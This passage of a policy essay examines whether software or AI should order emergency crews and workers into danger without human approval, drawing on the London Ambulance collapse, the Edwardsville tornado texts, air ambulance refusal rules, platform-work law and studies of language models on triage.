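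The last row of the table matters most for orders into danger. CONFIRE's dispatchers went on sending fire and rescue crews themselves, a group that covers every type of fire, hazardous materials and technical rescue. Ambulance crews face violence and traffic, and some Category 1 patients are lying next to whatever injured them. But most of this evidence comes from calls where the patient is in far more danger than the crew, so it supports automatic dispatch in general more strongly than automatic dispatch into places like a burning warehouse.

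The seconds saved can also be a small part of the wait. HTN's *South East Coast Ambulance Service progress on data platform, cloud, AI, auto-dispatch*, a trade-press report, says that SECAmb hoped automatic dispatch would allocate crews to Category 2 calls a minute sooner and had so far saved 11 seconds. According to The NHS Alliance, the average Category 2 response in England took 29 minutes and 13 seconds in May 2026. Eleven seconds is about 0.6% of that, and a full minute would be about 3%. A patient who waits half an hour is probably waiting for an ambulance to come free and reach her, and faster dispatch doesn't add ambulances. The same saving would be a larger share of the average Category 1 response, which took 7 minutes and 52 seconds, and each second matters more in those calls.

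Speed can even do harm. Turner (2017), who researches emergency care at the University of Sheffield, argued that decades of response-time targets had led ambulance services to dispatch vehicles before they knew what the problem was, send several to the same patient and repeatedly call vehicles off. Software that optimises for the same targets could make these mistakes faster.

The English remedy was to identify life-threatening calls within seconds and give call-takers longer to ask about the rest. At SECAmb, the clock for a less urgent call may not start for up to 240 seconds while staff find the right response. The difference makes sense because almost nothing a caller could add would change the decision to send the nearest ambulance to a cardiac arrest, while two more answers about a less urgent call might show that a different crew should go. Automatic dispatch therefore fits best where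 more information would not change the order. More information could change many orders that send people into danger, since a caller may not mention until the end that the gunman is still in the house.

### Checking while the crew drives

After SECAmb sends a crew to an emergency, the dispatchers and the crew can still decide that the crew should not enter the scene. Dispatchers must keep reviewing the incident until the crew reach the patient, and must speak to the crew if they receive any information about safety at the scene. If there is a clear danger, the control room and the crew agree on a rendezvous point where the crew can wait for another agency, such as the police. The crew also make their own assessment and may stay back, as long as they tell the control room why.

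In a more careful version of this view, the software sends the crew at once, so the caller loses no time, and a person checks the order while the crew is on the road. A dispatcher with a crew eight minutes away has time to ring the caller back, whereas a supervisor with a thirty-second countdown can barely read a proposal. The argument for human approval then supports requiring it before the crew goes in, but not necessarily before they leave the station.

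Whether this works depends on how far away the crew starts. At the chlorine plant, the nearest fire crew with chemical suits is fifteen minutes away. If software called them as soon as the gas detector went off, the supervisor would have that time to learn that the badge reader is broken. The two workers at the assembly point are perhaps a minute's walk from the storage room, so if software sent them automatically, there would be no time for the phone call. A defender of automatic dispatch could propose that software send the fire crew on its own but need approval to send the two workers.

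Sending first has its own risks. Driving at speed to an emergency is dangerous, and a crew sent to the wrong call isn't available for one that needs it. Someone also has to make the check afterwards. SECAmb's instructions on using the software's suggestions include "Do not click and forget", which suggests that some staff do.

Alongside automatic dispatch, CONFIRE introduced Quick Launch, under which dispatchers send the call to a crew before asking the standard questions if the caller reports, for example, chest pain or an unconscious person. This took about 15 seconds off the most urgent calls. But because this check comes after dispatch, a crew may already be driving when the caller first mentions a weapon, and they will learn of it only if someone passes it on.

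### What the New Orleans tool does

In the summer of 2026, New Orleans became the best-known supposed example of AI taking over emergency dispatch. In *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, Tyler (2026) wrote in the *Shreveport Times* that AI was now answering the city's emergency calls, under a headline that ended "instead of a human". Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that the *New York Post*, Fox and *Newsweek* ran similar stories.

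OPCD says the tool does something much narrower, and has done so since autumn 2023. It answers a call only after someone has reported a car crash and the control room has notified responders, and only if every call-taker is busy and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about the crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the tool says that 911 knows about the crash, asks anyone who was involved or has more information to stay on the line, and tells others they may hang up.

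New Orleans 911 gets many calls about the same crash because people there are keen to help. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings in 20 or more.

The original article contradicted its headline by stating that the AI would only direct emergency calls to a human dispatcher, but it left out the 200-metre limit and the condition that all call-takers must be busy. The corrected version, Tyler's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), includes both. According to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026), the newspaper's parent company changed the headline on 10 August and the newspaper apologised the next day.

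The New Orleans tool filters calls but doesn't send anyone, so it supports only the more modest claim that software can free dispatchers to think about the orders that need thought. A mistake could still leave someone without help. If a second crash happens 150 metres from the first, a driver who sees it might say yes when the tool asks about the first, because she thinks the question is about the second. She would then hang up, and nobody would send a crew. OPCD says its compliance team audits the tool heavily, but it doesn't say how often such mistakes happen.

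### Agencies with no expert to ask

The comparisons so far have been between software and a trained dispatcher, but some agencies have nobody with the relevant training. Head (2026), in *AI tools for aerial firefighting prompt optimism — and caution*, interviewed Thomas Grübler, a co-founder of OroraTech, which detects wildfires from its own satellites and uses AI to predict how they will spread. Grübler says some experts can forecast a fire's spread in their heads from long experience, but not every agency has such a person. As wildfires become more common, more agencies without that experience will have to manage them. He wants to give them tools that non-experts can use.

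This lowers the standard the software has to meet. A forecast that an experienced fire analyst would find mediocre may still be much better than a guess by a duty officer who has never seen a large wildfire. The officer's inexperience also weakens the case for human approval, because someone who can't tell a good forecast from a bad one adds little by approving a plan based on one.

It is hard to know whether the software does better. O'Hara recommends that an agency run the software alongside an independent human decision, record both and compare them with what happened. Agencies with no expert have the most to gain from the software, but they can't make that comparison. They could rely on a better-staffed agency's tests, but O'Hara wants the comparison made on an agency's own terrain and vegetation. Grübler himself says that proof is hard to get, because firefighters may never visit a remote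 fire that the satellites detect, leaving the company unable to confirm that it was real.

Grübler wants better tools for the people who decide, not automatic dispatch. His company is holding back a more independent AI agent until firefighters can trust it. An agency without an analyst could also telephone one in another region, since the time spent on the call would make almost no difference to a fire that will burn for days.

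### London, October 1992

The main historical objection to this view comes from London's attempt to automate ambulance dispatch. In 1990 the London Ambulance Service began planning a system that would be as close to fully automatic as possible. The software would propose the best ambulance for most calls, and only the most complex calls would need a human allocator. South West Thames Regional Health Authority notes that no other emergency service, certainly in the UK, had attempted so much. The service planned to go from paper to full automation in a single step. It missed its deadline of January 1992, introduced the system piece by piece over the following months, and then switched the whole of London over on 26 October.

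The inquiry's findings show how the failure built up.

1. The software needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. During the trials, crews' status reports were often incomplete, radio channels became overloaded at shift changes, and a software error hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.
2. Bad information, along with bugs in the software, led it to propose the wrong ambulances. It sometimes missed the nearest one.
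3. When events didn't match the computer's records, for instance because a crew had taken a different vehicle, the system produced an exception message. Staff had to sort these out by hand, which was slow.
4. Ambulances arrived late, so people rang again. Many of the repeat calls went into the system as new ones. The number of real incidents on 26 and 27 October was not exceptional, but the number of calls rose.
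5. There were too few call-takers to answer them. The staff had no paper records to fall back on, and managers had just rearranged the control room, so people were sitting away from the colleagues with whom they used to solve problems.

The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes the results. Calls disappeared, several ambulances turned up at the same incident, and others took hours to arrive. On 4 November a small programming error crashed the system completely. Nobody had properly tested the automatic switch to the backup, which also failed.

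Much of this was due to poor engineering and management. The service gave the main contract to a small software company that had never built such a system, and most of the potential suppliers had warned that the timetable was too short. The software was unfinished, and nobody had tested it under full load. These failings are not evidence against automatic dispatch itself, and the inquiry recommended that London build another computer system in stages.

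But the inquiry also says that the computer did not fail technically on 26 and 27 October. It worked as designed, and the design was wrong. A human allocator who has heard nothing from an ambulance for an hour can radio the crew to ask where they are. London's software treated its records as true and gave orders based on them, just as the chlorine plant's software would with a broken badge reader. Better programming would have fixed the error that hid every 53rd vehicle, but the records would still have been wrong whenever a crew pressed the wrong button or pressed it at the wrong time.

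The design also allowed little human correction. It needed absolute cooperation from control-room staff and crews, and the inquiry team wrote that the system would perform worse if people regularly second-guessed it. SECAmb, by contrast, tells its dispatchers to review the software's choices and change them.

The London case also gives little support to those who want a person to approve every order, because its procedure already included something close to human approval. The software proposed an ambulance, and the call-taker could accept the proposal and send it if the ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident. The inquiry says that the rules called for human judgement only when no ambulance was that close. But the call-taker who accepted a proposal had no way to know that the ambulance wasn't where her screen showed it.

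People still disagree about how many died. *Safety failure*, an account of the collapse in a text on medical computing, says that it is believed to have caused about 20 deaths. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team asked the media to make clear that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death. The absence of such a finding by early 1993 doesn't prove that nobody died because of a delay, but the figure of 20 needs more support than a report that it is believed. Either way, the people at risk were patients. The crews had a milder complaint, that the software kept sending them further from their home stations into areas they didn't know. London therefore provides evidence about *W* but little about *C*.

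A defender of automatic dispatch can fairly reply that this view would have forbidden the London system. It permits automatic dispatch only where software measurably does better, and months of trials had shown this software sending the wrong ambulances. The mistake was the decision to go ahead anyway. But that reply assumes that someone will look at the measurements and have the power to stop the project. In March 1992 the service's systems manager reported that the radio software was failing almost daily and that nobody had yet tested the communications network at full volume. The board had asked for his review but never received it.

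## The view that the person sent must be able to know and refuse

People who hold this view care less about who orders someone into danger than about what that person can do in response. An approver in an office is safe whatever happens to the crew. She may also be under pressure to approve because she has a queue of calls, a manager who watches response times and a customer who wants the job finished. The firefighter at the door has the strongest reason to judge the danger correctly and can often see, hear or smell things that a screen doesn't show, which is why, on this view, the protection should lie with the firefighter.

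On this view, the crew must know what the control room knows about the hazard, including what it is unsure of. They must also be able to refuse without losing pay, shifts or their jobs, and to reach someone with the authority to change the order. Each condition does little without the others. A crew that has heard nothing about the hazard can only guess whether to refuse. If refusing costs a week's wages, most people will go, and the control room will take their silence for agreement.

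Under this view, software may order a crew into danger without human approval as long as the crew really can refuse. If they can't, a named person's approval doesn't make the order acceptable. The best evidence for this view comes from a case in which people made every decision.

### A van near Edwardsville

On 10 December 2021 a tornado struck an Amazon delivery station in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six workers. A delivery driver was in her van about 30 miles away. Bloomberg News' *Amazon driver texts reveal chaos as Illinois tornado bore down* (2021) reproduces her messages with a dispatcher at an Amazon delivery contractor.

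At 7:08 p.m. she wrote that her radio had been going off. The dispatcher told her to keep driving, because the contractor couldn't call people back for a warning unless Amazon said so. At 7:40 she reported tornado sirens, and the dispatcher told her to keep delivering while they waited for word from Amazon. She answered that she would head back for her own safety, because there were only locked buildings around her and the worst of the storm was half an hour away. The dispatcher replied that the choice was hers, but the company would treat it as refusing her route and she would have no job in the morning. Later the dispatcher passed on Amazon's instruction to shelter where she was, and added that the wind had just broken a door at the warehouse.

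The driver knew about the danger well before the office acted on it. In a letter to three members of Congress, Amazon (2022) wrote that the delivery station received its tornado warning at 8:06 p.m. and then began asking contractors to have their drivers take shelter. The driver had reported sirens 26 minutes earlier. The delay probably occurred because the 8:06 warning covered the area around the warehouse and she was somewhere else. This is the weakness of leaving the decision to people at the centre, who were watching the weather over the building rather than over the van.

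Amazon told Bloomberg News that the dispatcher had not followed standard safety practice, should have told the driver to seek shelter as soon as she mentioned sirens, and should never have threatened her job. Amazon's own policy therefore supported her taking shelter, but it didn't help her, because her contractor was telling her the opposite and the only person she was texting said the decision belonged to another company.

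The dispatcher was partly right. The tornado touched down at 8:28 and hit a building across the highway from the driver's station, and a 30-mile drive begun at 7:45 could have brought her there shortly before it struck. She needed directions to a sturdy, open building, but the messages contain none. The broken door suggests that the dispatcher was hardly safer than she was, so distance from the danger can't have been the main problem. The dispatcher's lack of authority and fear of displeasing the customer explain the messages better.

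We can't tell from one exchange how often dispatchers behave like this, but it shows that having a person in the loop isn't enough, even when that person has half an hour to think and someone at the scene is describing the danger.

### Three to go, one to say no

American air ambulance helicopter crews have a better arrangement. *Helicopter Air Ambulance Operations* (2015), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends the rule "three to go, one to say no", under which the pilot or either of the two medical crew members can stop the flight. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, a crew member can do so for any reason, with no questions asked.

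The pilot can't decide to take off on her own, either. Industry practice requires her to go through the risks with an operations control specialist or another authorised person, and a manager must also approve the flight if the risk score passes a set limit. Air ambulances therefore use both human approval and refusal, but refusal carries more weight. Under FAA guidance, the pilot's decision to decline, cancel, divert or end a flight overrides everyone else's decision to continue, so a manager can't make her fly.

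The pilot also decides without knowing how ill the patient is. ASTNA's *Helicopter Shopping*, a 2025 statement by six associations of transport nurses, pilots and other emergency staff, says that the people taking the request leave out medical details on purpose. A pilot who hears that a four-year-old is dying may be more willing to believe that the cloud is high enough to fly. The hospital or the ambulance crew on the ground judges whether the patient needs a helicopter, and the flight crew judge whether flying is safe.

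The arithmetic at the chlorine plant weighed the chance of saving someone against the risk to the rescuers. The air ambulance rule leaves the pilot only *r*, the risk to the crew, and she considers whether it stays below the limit. Counting lives alone, this will sometimes give the wrong answer. If a flight would certainly save the patient and each of three crew members had a one in a thousand chance of dying, it would save one life at an expected cost of 0.003, and a strict limit might still forbid it. The rule is worth that loss if pilots who know about the patient tend to underestimate *r*. So a crew needs to know everything about the hazard, but may judge it better without knowing how desperate the caller is. (The two workers at the chlorine plant have no such protection. They know exactly who is missing.)

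Suppose, for illustration, that any of three crew members can veto a flight, and each has an even chance of recognising one that shouldn't go. One person alone would stop half of these flights, and three would stop 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The crew would also refuse more safe flights. If each person wrongly refuses one safe flight in twenty, the three together refuse 1 − 0.95³ of them, or about 14%. The figures for three people assume that they judge independently. If none of them has seen the forecast, three vetoes are no better than one.

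On 29 January 2019, a Survival Flight air ambulance helicopter crashed near Zaleski, Ohio, on its way to collect a patient, killing the pilot, flight nurse and paramedic. The NTSB's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Collision with Terrain* (2020), the federal accident report, found that two other operators had already turned the flight down because of the weather. Survival Flight's night pilot accepted it after about 28 seconds, but his shift was ending, so a colleague who was just arriving flew instead. She went straight to the helicopter, which was already running, and left. She didn't know about the earlier refusals, and investigators found no record that she had received a weather briefing. Neither pilot had filled in the required risk assessment. The helicopter probably flew into snow so thick that she lost sight of the ground.

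Survival Flight's risk form had no item for whether anyone else had refused the flight. When investigators scored the flight on a form with all of the FAA's recommended items, its risk rating was two levels higher. NTSB's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Operator’s Poor Safety Management, Inadequate Oversight* (2020) reports that current and former employees said in interviews that managers pressed them to take flights others had declined. The investigators also found that pilots faced punishment for safety decisions. By the industry's own standard, everyone aboard had the power to cancel the flight. The crash is the strongest evidence that this power does little unless the people who hold it are informed and are protected when they use it.

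It also shows how "helicopter shopping", which means asking one operator after another until one says yes, can undo a refusal. In the invented figures above, a crew of three accepts a bad flight one time in eight. A hospital that asks four such crews in turn will find one willing to go about 41% of the time (1 − 0.875⁴). Each extra operator the hospital can call therefore makes a bad flight more likely, even though extra crew members make it less likely.

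ASTNA doesn't want hospitals to stop at the first refusal, because a second operator may be nearer or have better instruments. It wants hospitals to pass on the reason for the refusal with the request, and the FAA tells operators to ask for it. The same rule should apply to dispatch software. Otherwise a program can offer a declined job to the next nearest crew without saying why the first crew declined, and do it in ten seconds rather than the half hour a hospital technician needs by telephone.

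### Turning down a fire assignment

Wildland firefighters in the United States have a written procedure for refusing. NWCG's *Refusing Risk*, a page from the group that coordinates standards among the country's wildfire agencies, defines a "turn down" as a case where someone has decided that an assignment can't go ahead as given and has failed to negotiate an alternative. It lists four possible grounds:

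- the assignment violates safe work practices;
- conditions such as the weather make it unsafe;
- the crew lacks the qualifications or experience;
- the equipment is defective.

A firefighter who refuses a job tells the supervisor directly, and should suggest a safer way to do it if there is one. The supervisor must tell the safety officer at once, or a more senior commander if there isn't a safety officer. If the supervisor then asks another crew, the supervisor must tell them that somebody has already refused and why. NWCG's *Properly Refusing Risk* puts the same duty on anyone, including the dispatch office, who reassigns a job that the pilot of a firefighting aircraft has turned down.

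A turn down doesn't stop the operation, unlike a refusal under the air ambulance rule. It protects the person who refuses and sends a warning up the chain of command, but another crew may still go. Sending another crew makes sense if it has training the first one lacked, but much less sense if the problem is the wind, which is the same for both. The duty to pass on the reason for the refusal is meant to distinguish these cases, but it relies on a supervisor who needs the job done to report the objection honestly.

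Even when there is a written procedure for refusing, people may still be threatened for using it. In the Department of the Interior's 2016 safety alert *How to Properly Refuse Risk in Aviation*, two federal agencies passed on complaints from companies that supply aircraft for firefighting. The companies said some flight crews had turned down missions because of weather or visibility and were then threatened with dismissal from the assignment or action against their contracts. The agencies told staff to report any such threat to the regional and national aviation safety managers.

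These crews had the same problem as the driver near Edwardsville. The organisation that wanted the job done was not their employer, and it could punish a refusal by taking its business elsewhere. A rule against retaliation therefore has to cover the customer too. Otherwise an employer can promise in good faith that nobody will suffer for refusing, and still lose the contract because someone refused.

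### When there is no time to decide

The obvious objection is that an emergency service can't work if each crew member stops to decide at every call whether to go. Firefighters inside a building depend on the colleague running the pump, and callers depend on somebody coming. Crew members also chose a dangerous job, and anyone who declines the dangerous parts leaves them to everyone else.

A refusal can take seconds, partly because most of the deciding can happen beforehand. Crews learn a list of weather limits, qualifications and equipment checks in training, then compare the situation with it. NWCG's *How to Properly Refuse Risk* is a half-hour module in the annual refresher course for wildland firefighters, which is a small amount of time to spend on making refusals quick and ordinary.

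Accepting a dangerous job doesn't mean accepting every danger. *When to Say No*, union guidance from California Professional Firefighters, tells members that no employer has the right to force them to take an unacceptable risk, particularly when there is a safer way to do the work. It means risks that go beyond the boundaries of the job. Those boundaries are vague, but fighting a house fire with a good water supply is clearly part of the job, while it may not be if there is no water and the roof is sagging.

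The timing of a refusal matters too. If a firefighter declines at the station, there is time to find someone else, but if she walks away from the pump, she endangers the people inside. Once others are relying on her, she should call for everyone to withdraw together. This limits the right of refusal considerably, but it is consistent with the view.

A harder objection is that people often don't refuse when they should. The right to refuse doesn't protect people who would be ashamed to use it, and in emergency work that may be most of them. At the chlorine plant, a colleague may be dying in the storage room, and the two workers will probably want to go in whatever the supervisor says. No policy can make it painless for them to stay outside. An attendant under a permit to work at least has an order to stay out.

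The crew can also base a refusal only on what they can find out. The two workers can't see that the badge reader is faulty, but a radio message could tell them in five seconds: "One person missing, last badge entry is the storage room, reader unreliable tonight." Software that sends orders automatically could include such a warning every time, but only if it had detected the fault.

### What the law protects

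Many countries give employees a *right of refusal*, a protected right to decline a task they reasonably believe is seriously dangerous. The conditions vary, but usually the danger must also be imminent, and workers must first raise it with their employer if they have time.

The right to refuse work that you reasonably believe is dangerous depends on having information about the danger. Suppose software sends a technician to inspect a valve at 14 Mill Road and leaves out that a neighbour has reported a smell of gas. She knows of no reason to refuse, so it won't occur to her. If she stays away because of a bad feeling, she may struggle to show afterwards that her belief was reasonable, because the facts that would justify it are in the software's records and she never saw them. An employer who lets software give such orders should at least have to send those facts with the order.

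Legal protection is also slow. A tribunal may give a sacked driver her job back a year later, but she has to decide in the van whether to count on that.

People who get their work through an app often have a different difficulty. Many are self-employed, at least on paper, and can turn down any job, but refusing can still cost them money. Suppose a courier earns a weekly bonus for accepting 90% of offers. During a storm she gets twenty offers and declines three because the streets are under water. Her acceptance rate falls to 85% and she loses the bonus. The app hasn't ordered her to do anything, so legally there may be no order to refuse. If the fee went up because other couriers had gone home, the flood also made the offers more tempting. She may not know whether refusing affects later offers, and that uncertainty is a reason to accept even if it doesn't.

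App-based drivers can also be harder to warn. On the day of the Edwardsville tornado, the delivery station had 50 routes scheduled for Amazon Flex, whose drivers choose their own work and use their own vehicles. In its letter to Congress, Amazon explained how it warned its employees and contractors, but not how it warned the Flex drivers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive tries to address some of this. Its safety article requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems create for workers, and forbids them to use those systems in ways that put workers under undue pressure. A bonus that a courier loses by staying out of a flood looks like an example of such pressure. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a guide by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms.

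Several EU countries will probably miss the deadline. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, called progress across the EU slow. The Czech draft she describes would presume that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, and protection against dangerous work tends to come with employment. Its main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by 28 September 2026, although the upper house had asked the government for a bill three days earlier.

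New South Wales puts the duty on the business and relies less on the worker's refusal. Under a 2026 amendment to its workplace safety law, a business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its digital work systems don't put a worker's health and safety at risk. The definition of such a system, quoted in OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, includes any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". According to LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in a lawyers' journal, this makes the allocation of work by an algorithm a safety risk that the business has to control. The article's examples include excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, which mostly cause harm slowly, but the law's general wording seems broad enough to cover an app that sends a courier into a flooded street.

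Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm, says a business can't excuse itself by blaming software further up the chain. The firm also explained that the main duties would start on a date fixed by proclamation, not when the Act received assent in February. Unlike a right of refusal, this kind of duty protects people who never find out about the danger. But it gives no immediate help to a worker who has noticed a danger that the business has missed.

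### When software does the hiring

RentAHuman is a new kind of online marketplace where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can hire people for physical work without a dispatcher or employer in between. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent searches for a suitable person, books them and pays from its own digital wallet. Most of the jobs are things that software can't do, such as collecting parcels, attending meetings, taking photographs and checking conditions at a place.

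JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports, using the platform's figure, that more than 776,000 people have signed up. That is little indication of how many of them work. The commentary's writer, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

Software doesn't post all of the jobs, either. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 of them and found that 99, about a third, came in through channels meant for programs. An agent may not have initiated all 99, since a person can write a script that posts a job. The study looked for abuse and found tasks involving credential fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance, at a median price of $25 per worker. It then tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with one false alarm. The marketplace had no such screening.

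The study didn't look for danger to the people hired, but a platform that doesn't check whether a job is a fraud is unlikely to check whether it is safe. Workers can easily refuse, since nobody has to take a job and there is no contract to lose, but they may not know about the danger. An agent checking whether a warehouse is still standing after an explosion could offer $25 for a photograph of the north door. The person who accepts may learn nothing about the explosion, and if she smells gas when she gets there, she can ask only the agent.

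## Can software judge danger well enough?

The case for automatic dispatch depends on software doing measurably better than dispatchers. Supporters of human approval doubt that it does better when the order is dangerous. Those who prioritize the crew's power to refuse worry more narrowly that software can't warn a crew about a hazard it fails to detect.

Deciding whether to send people into danger requires judging how urgently help is needed, judging how dangerous the task is, and weighing the two. Software can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a woman rings to say that her husband has stopped breathing after a fight with a neighbour. The urgency is easy to judge, since his heart has probably stopped. The danger to the paramedics depends on where the neighbour is and whether he has a knife. Someone must then weigh the urgency against the danger and decide whether the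 paramedics should go straight in or wait round the corner for the police. In the arithmetic for the chlorine plant, *p* × *s* stood for urgency and *r* for danger, and comparing *p* × *s* with 2*r* weighed one against the other.

Most published tests of dispatch software measure only urgency. A program that classes this call as a cardiac arrest would get a perfect score on such a test, even if it then sent two paramedics to a man with a knife.

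### How well software judges urgency

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 that met the criteria for their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*. Eleven tried to recognise or classify the patient's condition, for instance by detecting a cardiac arrest during the call. Five dealt with dispatch decisions, such as which request should come first, whether a traffic crash needs lights and sirens, and which route the ambulance should take. The other two produced simulated calls. None of the studies tried to predict whether the crew would get hurt.

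The evidence is limited even for urgency. Eleven of the studies developed a model from old records, but none tested it on independent data, such as another region's calls, or checked its calibration, meaning whether events the software gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration matters for orders into danger because a program can rank scenes perfectly from safest to most dangerous and still estimate every risk at half its true size. At the chlorine plant with the faulty badge reader, software that halved *r* would estimate the expected loss from going in at 0.05 lives instead of 0.1. Since that is less than the 0.08 lives that going in is expected to save, the software would send the two workers in.

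Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials, and Lee and colleagues report that these showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. (A trial like this can fail because the software is wrong or because dispatchers ignore it when it is right.)

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are newer to this work. Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage*, asked whether one could accurately prioritise requests for ambulances. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's decisions agreed moderately to strongly with those of paramedics. Agreement is a sensible first check, but it can't show that software does better than people, because any difference from the paramedics is counted as the software's error.

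Li and colleagues built a system in which one language model plays the caller and another plays the dispatcher. It covers 32 kinds of complaint and six kinds of caller, including bystanders and people who speak a different language from the dispatcher. Four physicians rated 100 of the resulting conversations. The dispatcher model contacted the right additional services in 94% of cases, gave advice in 91% and, in 97%, told the caller to ring back if necessary. No human dispatcher handled the same calls, so these scores don't show whether the software does better than a person would.

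The simulated calls are also easier than real ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations leave out background noise and extreme distress. The models playing the caller and the dispatcher draw on the same reference material, so the caller is unlikely to have an emergency that the dispatcher's list doesn't cover. The cases come from hospital records, which describe what was wrong with the patient but seldom mention hazards to responders, such as a dog in the hall or a smell of gas.

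The simulated dispatcher's instructions include asking about safety at the scene, but none of the seven questions on the physicians' form covered how well it judged the danger to the crew. The closest question was whether it had contacted the right other services, since a crew going to a stabbing needs the police. But failing to contact the police and failing to contact the fire service count the same on that question. The physicians' ratings also differed most clearly there.

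*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three more recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the right level of urgency in 77% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. In the 50 answers about high-risk cases, they rated the urgency too low 4, 8 and 11 times respectively.

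Results were worse on *HealthCraft* (2026), a set of simulated emergency-medicine tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5% of trials, and GPT-5.4 in 34%. Claude passed about a quarter of the tasks on a single try, but only 14% on all three tries. That inconsistency would matter in a control room, where the same kind of call comes in every night and crews expect the same response.

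Together, these results make it plausible that software can recognise a few clear emergencies well enough to send an ambulance. They are weak evidence that it can judge harder cases, and they provide almost no evidence about danger to the crew.

### What dispatchers know that the record lacks

The closest tests of how well software judges physical danger come from robotics. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models on safety problems for AI that controls a physical machine, including hazardous operations and unsafe equipment. GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall risk rate, at 9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 69%. Because the models differ so much, an agency needs results for the particular model it plans to use. Most models handled equipment and surroundings better than safety procedures and the norms of working with people. That is mildly encouraging, but dispatchers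 often have to deal with hazards that nobody has described.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a desk in Wales where two people, a critical care clinician and an allocator, monitor emergency medical calls for the whole country. Nearly 2,000 calls come in each day, and the pair send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. The researcher observed the staff for more than 50 hours and also recorded their interactions in detail during 22 hours of shifts. The two spoke to each other or to somebody outside about once every two minutes. Most often they shared news about the overall situation, such as which team would soon be free, often without being asked.

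The staff kept much of this information in their heads or on paper, not in a database. They knew where each team was and when it was likely to finish, which hospital was short of space that day, and which team had started its shift with an equipment problem. They also knew that an ambulance crew's real skills and equipment often differed from the official list.

Such details affect danger as well as urgency. A rescuer's chance of dying depends partly on the rescuer, so the same address is more dangerous for a crew whose radio keeps cutting out than for a crew whose radio works. Software that rates only the address would assign both crews the same risk.

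The staff also learn by listening and asking. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask whether that is the patient, because a baby who can cry can breathe. After a road accident, they might ask how far away the cyclist landed or whether the van has a dent. The written record can omit such facts. For example, when a heavy object has fallen on someone who also fell, the call-taker may code the incident as a fall. The standard questions are then about the fall and may never cover the crushing injury.

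Staff at the desk accepted that software might help them choose which calls to open, but they didn't want it to suggest dispatches, partly because they doubted that an algorithm could ask useful follow-up questions. The simulated dispatcher in *DispatchMAS*, however, asked questions throughout its calls, and physicians mostly rated the questions highly for relevance. The missing information is a more lasting problem, because even an excellent model can't account for a broken radio that nobody has entered into the system. Agencies could ask staff to enter every such change, but Wilson and colleagues heard that this would be too much work and would leave less attention for clinical decisions.

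People also judge danger poorly when they have little information. The Welsh service once let its ordinary call-takers flag calls that might need a specialist team. They flagged many calls that didn't need one and missed many that did, so the service removed the feature. Specialists do better partly because of their training and partly because they can phone the scene.

The Welsh study is mostly about which patients would benefit, so it gives little direct evidence on how well dispatchers judge danger to crews. The clearest danger is bad flying weather, which the pilot judges rather than the desk, as in American air ambulances. Crews also see signs of danger on arrival that neither software nor a dispatcher can use until somebody at the scene reports them. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 American emergency clinicians, gives the example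 of bystanders whose behaviour suggests that the scene isn't safe.

### When the data gets worse

The information that does reach the software can also be wrong. TracPlus describes this problem in aircraft that fight wildfires. Their sensors are exposed to vibration, changing temperatures and patchy connections, and in many cases nobody has checked them since installation. GPS quality declines over a fire season, but the software displays its recommendations with the same apparent certainty throughout. Agencies tend to check the data after the season ends, when it is too late to correct the orders that relied on it.

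An error that hardly matters when software judges urgency can be serious when it judges danger. A position that is wrong by 200 metres barely changes how soon an aircraft will arrive, but it could put a ground crew on the wrong side of a fire.

O'Hara says this finding comes from a two-year analysis of half a million operational records. He doesn't say how large the errors were or how many recommendations they changed, so the paper describes a believable mechanism but doesn't show how large the problem is.

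He also cites the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, in which software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots couldn't overcome it, and 346 people died. Software that sends people into a storage room based on one badge reader has a similar weakness. A camera over the door would help, because the software could stop and ask for a person whenever the camera and the badge log disagreed.

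### Weighing danger against the goal

Even with good information about urgency and danger, software has to weigh one against the other. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models make a related choice, using invented management decisions with two options each. One option met the goal but did some harm, and the other avoided the harm but did worse on the goal. In one farming example, the more productive option injured some of the workers.

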